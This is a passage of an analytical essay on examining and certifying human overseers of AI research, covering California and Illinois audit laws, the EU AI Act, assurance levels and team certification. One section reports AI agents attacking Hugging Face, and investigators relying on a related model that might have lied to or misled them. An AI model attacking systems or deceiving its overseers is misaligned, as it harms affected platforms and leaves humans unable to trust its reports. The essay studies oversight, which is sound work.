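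A government institute could examine candidates itself, as the NRC does with reactor operators, and the law could give it access that others have to negotiate. The European Union has taken a step in this direction for models. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, which can alert the European Commission to a dangerous general-purpose model. A third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. But a government that wants its own country's companies to lead may not welcome an examiner who fails most of their overseers.

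The developer and an outside organization could also divide the work. The developer would supply the reports, models and computing time, while the outside organization would choose which reports to use, write the answer key and mark the answers. It should draw the reports at random from the developer's full research record, because a developer that selected them could hand over its tidiest work. A state agency could assign the outside organization, so that no developer could replace a strict examiner.

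### What recent laws require

Most of the new laws deal with outside auditors, who check a developer's systems and procedures. The laws generally don't cover an overseer who reviews research inside the company, but they show how lawmakers have tried to ensure that people who check AI are competent.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two such laws in California on September 9, 2026. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has "personnel with sufficient technical expertise" and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Companies may pay these organizations at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results. The law doesn't require developers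 to hire one.

The other law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells an audit of compliance with California's AI laws after the start of 2029 to register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must list any relevant certifications and describe their procedures. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months, had a significant part in the matter under audit. The people on each audit must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically meet these rules on independence and competence, although passing an accounting exam is not evidence that someone can find a flaw in an AI experiment.

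Illinois goes further by requiring audits. According to the law firm Cooley, from 2028 the largest developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's AI safety law. The auditor must have appropriate expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

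The EU's AI Act comes closest to the subject of this certificate because it concerns the individuals who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk systems, to deal with risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Article 26 will require organizations that use such systems to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules are aimed at uses such as medicine and critical infrastructure, so they probably don't cover an overseer of AI agents doing research in a laboratory.

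| | Who must be competent | Who chooses the people |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | The organization, through its staff | The organization, which the state approves |
| AB 1405 (California) | The team on each audit, taken together | The auditing firm |
| Illinois | The auditor | The developer hires the auditor |
| EU AI Act | Each person assigned to oversight | The organization that uses the system |

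These provisions deal with qualifications, conflicts of interest and procedure. None of them includes a test of whether an individual can find flaws, so someone who always overlooks a clue in a folder name could satisfy them all. AB 1405 comes closest by requiring auditors to explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods, but this requirement doesn't apply to auditors who make no such claims.

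Regulators could still add a test without a new law. Under SB 813, an organization must have "demonstrated expertise" in assessing risks, and the agency could decide that finding planted errors counts as demonstrating it. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further standards of competence. An earlier draft of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems. The final version only requires the agency to consider existing standards when it decides which organizations qualify.

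#### Changes since September

On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger rules. Their November proposals include state standards and mandatory independent testing while models are being trained, developed and deployed, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

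The experts also want California to license the verification organizations and to revoke the license of any that lose their independence or technical expertise. According to CalMatters, the state would also consider assigning auditors to companies. Licensed organizations would have access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These proposals have no legal force until the legislature acts.

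If the state could revoke auditors' licenses for lack of expertise, it would have a reason to measure expertise. But CalMatters' summary mentions no examination for individual auditors, and without one, an agency would probably discover that an auditor was incompetent only after the auditor had missed something serious.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits also vary in thoroughness, whoever does them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so that outsiders can judge how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organization, including models used only internally.

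Level 1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for advanced AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them less dependent on the companies' own statements. Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

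Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and smaller organizations could form consortia to cover all four. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms should prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Auditors should choose their own measures, and each finding should lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

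The proposal includes an accreditation program for individuals, with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. A separate "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. It is modeled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Several contributors work at organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organizations would gain customers if audits became routine. This is a reason to want the auditor of auditors to be independent of these organizations, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

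A certificate for overseers could have levels. At the lowest level, the developer would supply the reports and the answer key, and the examiner would only supervise the test. At a middle level, the examiner would choose the reports and rerun the experiments behind the key. At the highest level, the examiner would also plant errors in the overseers' ordinary work without the developer's managers knowing which reports were tests. An employer could then see why two overseers with the same hit rate held certificates of different value.

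### An inquiry that ran on the company's own model

Even an examiner with no formal tie to a developer may depend on its tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and METR investigated. METR is a separate organization, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in free credits to run the inquiry, TNW reports. METR used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages they had exchanged. A version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators said they could not rule out that the model had lied to them or deliberately misled them.

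METR's use of a model is understandable. At one minute per message, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages, and the inquiry lasted six days. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. His candor and the published caveats count against the suspicion that OpenAI's money bought a favorable verdict. But relying on the model would be a problem even if METR had paid full price, because an honest investigator working from its summary will miss any kind of misconduct the model tends to overlook.

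Rules about money and employment don't cover this problem. Free credits are not a payment that depends on the results, and METR's staff can all be free of ties to OpenAI. But SB 813's criteria mention "operational" dependence on the company under assessment, and the agency could interpret this to cover an assessor that can read the evidence only with the company's model. It would then have to decide how much reliance to allow, because few organizations can build such models themselves.

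An examiner of overseers would face the same temptation, since a developer might offer its best model to screen the "sound" reports and mark the answers, and the examiner might have no other way to review 80 reports per candidate. Using that model would bring back the problem of shared mistakes if a similar model had taught the candidates. The developer might also refuse to let the examiner send confidential research to a rival company's model. An openly available model running on the examiner's own computers would keep the research private but might be less capable.

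People can at least check a random sample of the records the model dismissed. Suppose the model finds nothing wrong in 1,000 records. If people read 60 of them and also find nothing, the model could still plausibly have missed problems in about 5 percent, or 50 records. To bring that figure down to 1 percent, they would have to read about 300 records and find nothing. A small sample is therefore likely to expose a model that misses problems everywhere, but unlikely to catch one that conceals a few important ones.

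### Certifying teams or persons

AB 1405 requires that people "collectively possess" the necessary skills, which reflects the way much oversight is done. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as often shared among several people, such as an operator who watches individual outputs, a specialist who reviews doubtful cases and a developer who looks for changes over time. A team can also succeed at a task that none of its members could do alone.

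Suppose a third of all flaws are in the code, a third are in the statistics, and a third are flaws in the design of the test, such as the folder name. Each of three overseers specializes in one kind, catching 90 percent of the flaws in her specialty and 30 percent of the others. Her overall hit rate is 50 percent, so an examiner would probably fail her. But if all three read every report and their misses are unrelated within each kind of flaw, together they catch about 95 percent, because only 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 5 percent, of flaws get past all three.

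This team also raises more false alarms. If each member independently flags 10 percent of sound reports by mistake, 27 percent of sound reports will get at least one false flag. The team's hit rate also depends on who is in it. If the statistician leaves, the other two catch 79 percent of flaws overall but only 51 percent of statistical flaws. A certificate for the team would have to lapse whenever a member left, and the developer would need to test the new group.

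Individuals who are certified can keep their certificates when they change teams or employers. Certifying them separately also reveals who can't do the work. In a team examination, a weak member can agree with a strong one all week and go unnoticed until she has to review a report by herself. Testing 30 people individually also gives 30 results, while testing them in teams of three gives only 10.

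The better choice depends on who decides whether to accept a report. If one person can accept it, the issuer should certify individuals. It could add endorsements for specialties, as Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors, so that the three specialists wouldn't have to fail. If a developer always has several people read each report, the issuer should also test them together.

But a certificate is of little use if its holder can't act on what she finds. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the power to do it. An overseer whose manager can ignore a flag without giving a reason is in that position, however well she did in the examination.

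### Unearned confidence and reputation

At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that AI auditing still lacked objective standards. She argued that a registry without them would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied in effect that businesses depend on audited accounts and that registered auditors could inspire similar confidence in AI. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for such audits, but Bennett's objection is sound when nobody has tested whether the auditors can find problems.

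AB 1405 shows how a label can suggest more than it means. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in all their advertising, so customers will probably see the number more often than the notice. An early version of SB 813 would have given a label even more weight. If a model certified by an approved body later caused harm, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the law as passed, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

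The danger for a developer is that it will stop checking. Suppose that an overseer reads 100 reports, 20 of them flawed, and that a rerun always exposes a flaw:

| Overseer | Flaws that get through if the developer reruns half of the accepted reports | If it reruns none |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate, hit rate 60% | 4 | 8 |
| Certificate, hit rate 75% | 2.5 | 5 |
| False pass, hit rate 25% | 7.5 | 15 |

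A developer that distrusts the uncertified overseer and reruns half of what she accepts lets through 4 flawed reports. If it instead hires a certified overseer who really is better, and cancels the reruns because of her certificate, it lets through 5. If her certificate was a false pass, it lets through 15.

A good reputation can also lead executives to stop checking someone, and it comes with no hit rate that could prove them wrong. Reputation is more reliable when it comes from people who have examined someone's work, as Callaham's journal editors had, but an overseer who finished her training last month has no record of examined work.

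A developer that has to choose between the two should prefer the test, as long as it keeps rerunning the same share of accepted reports at first. Those reruns will show whether certified overseers let fewer flaws through than uncertified ones. Until the reruns show that they do, the issuer could report only scores and withhold the word "certified".
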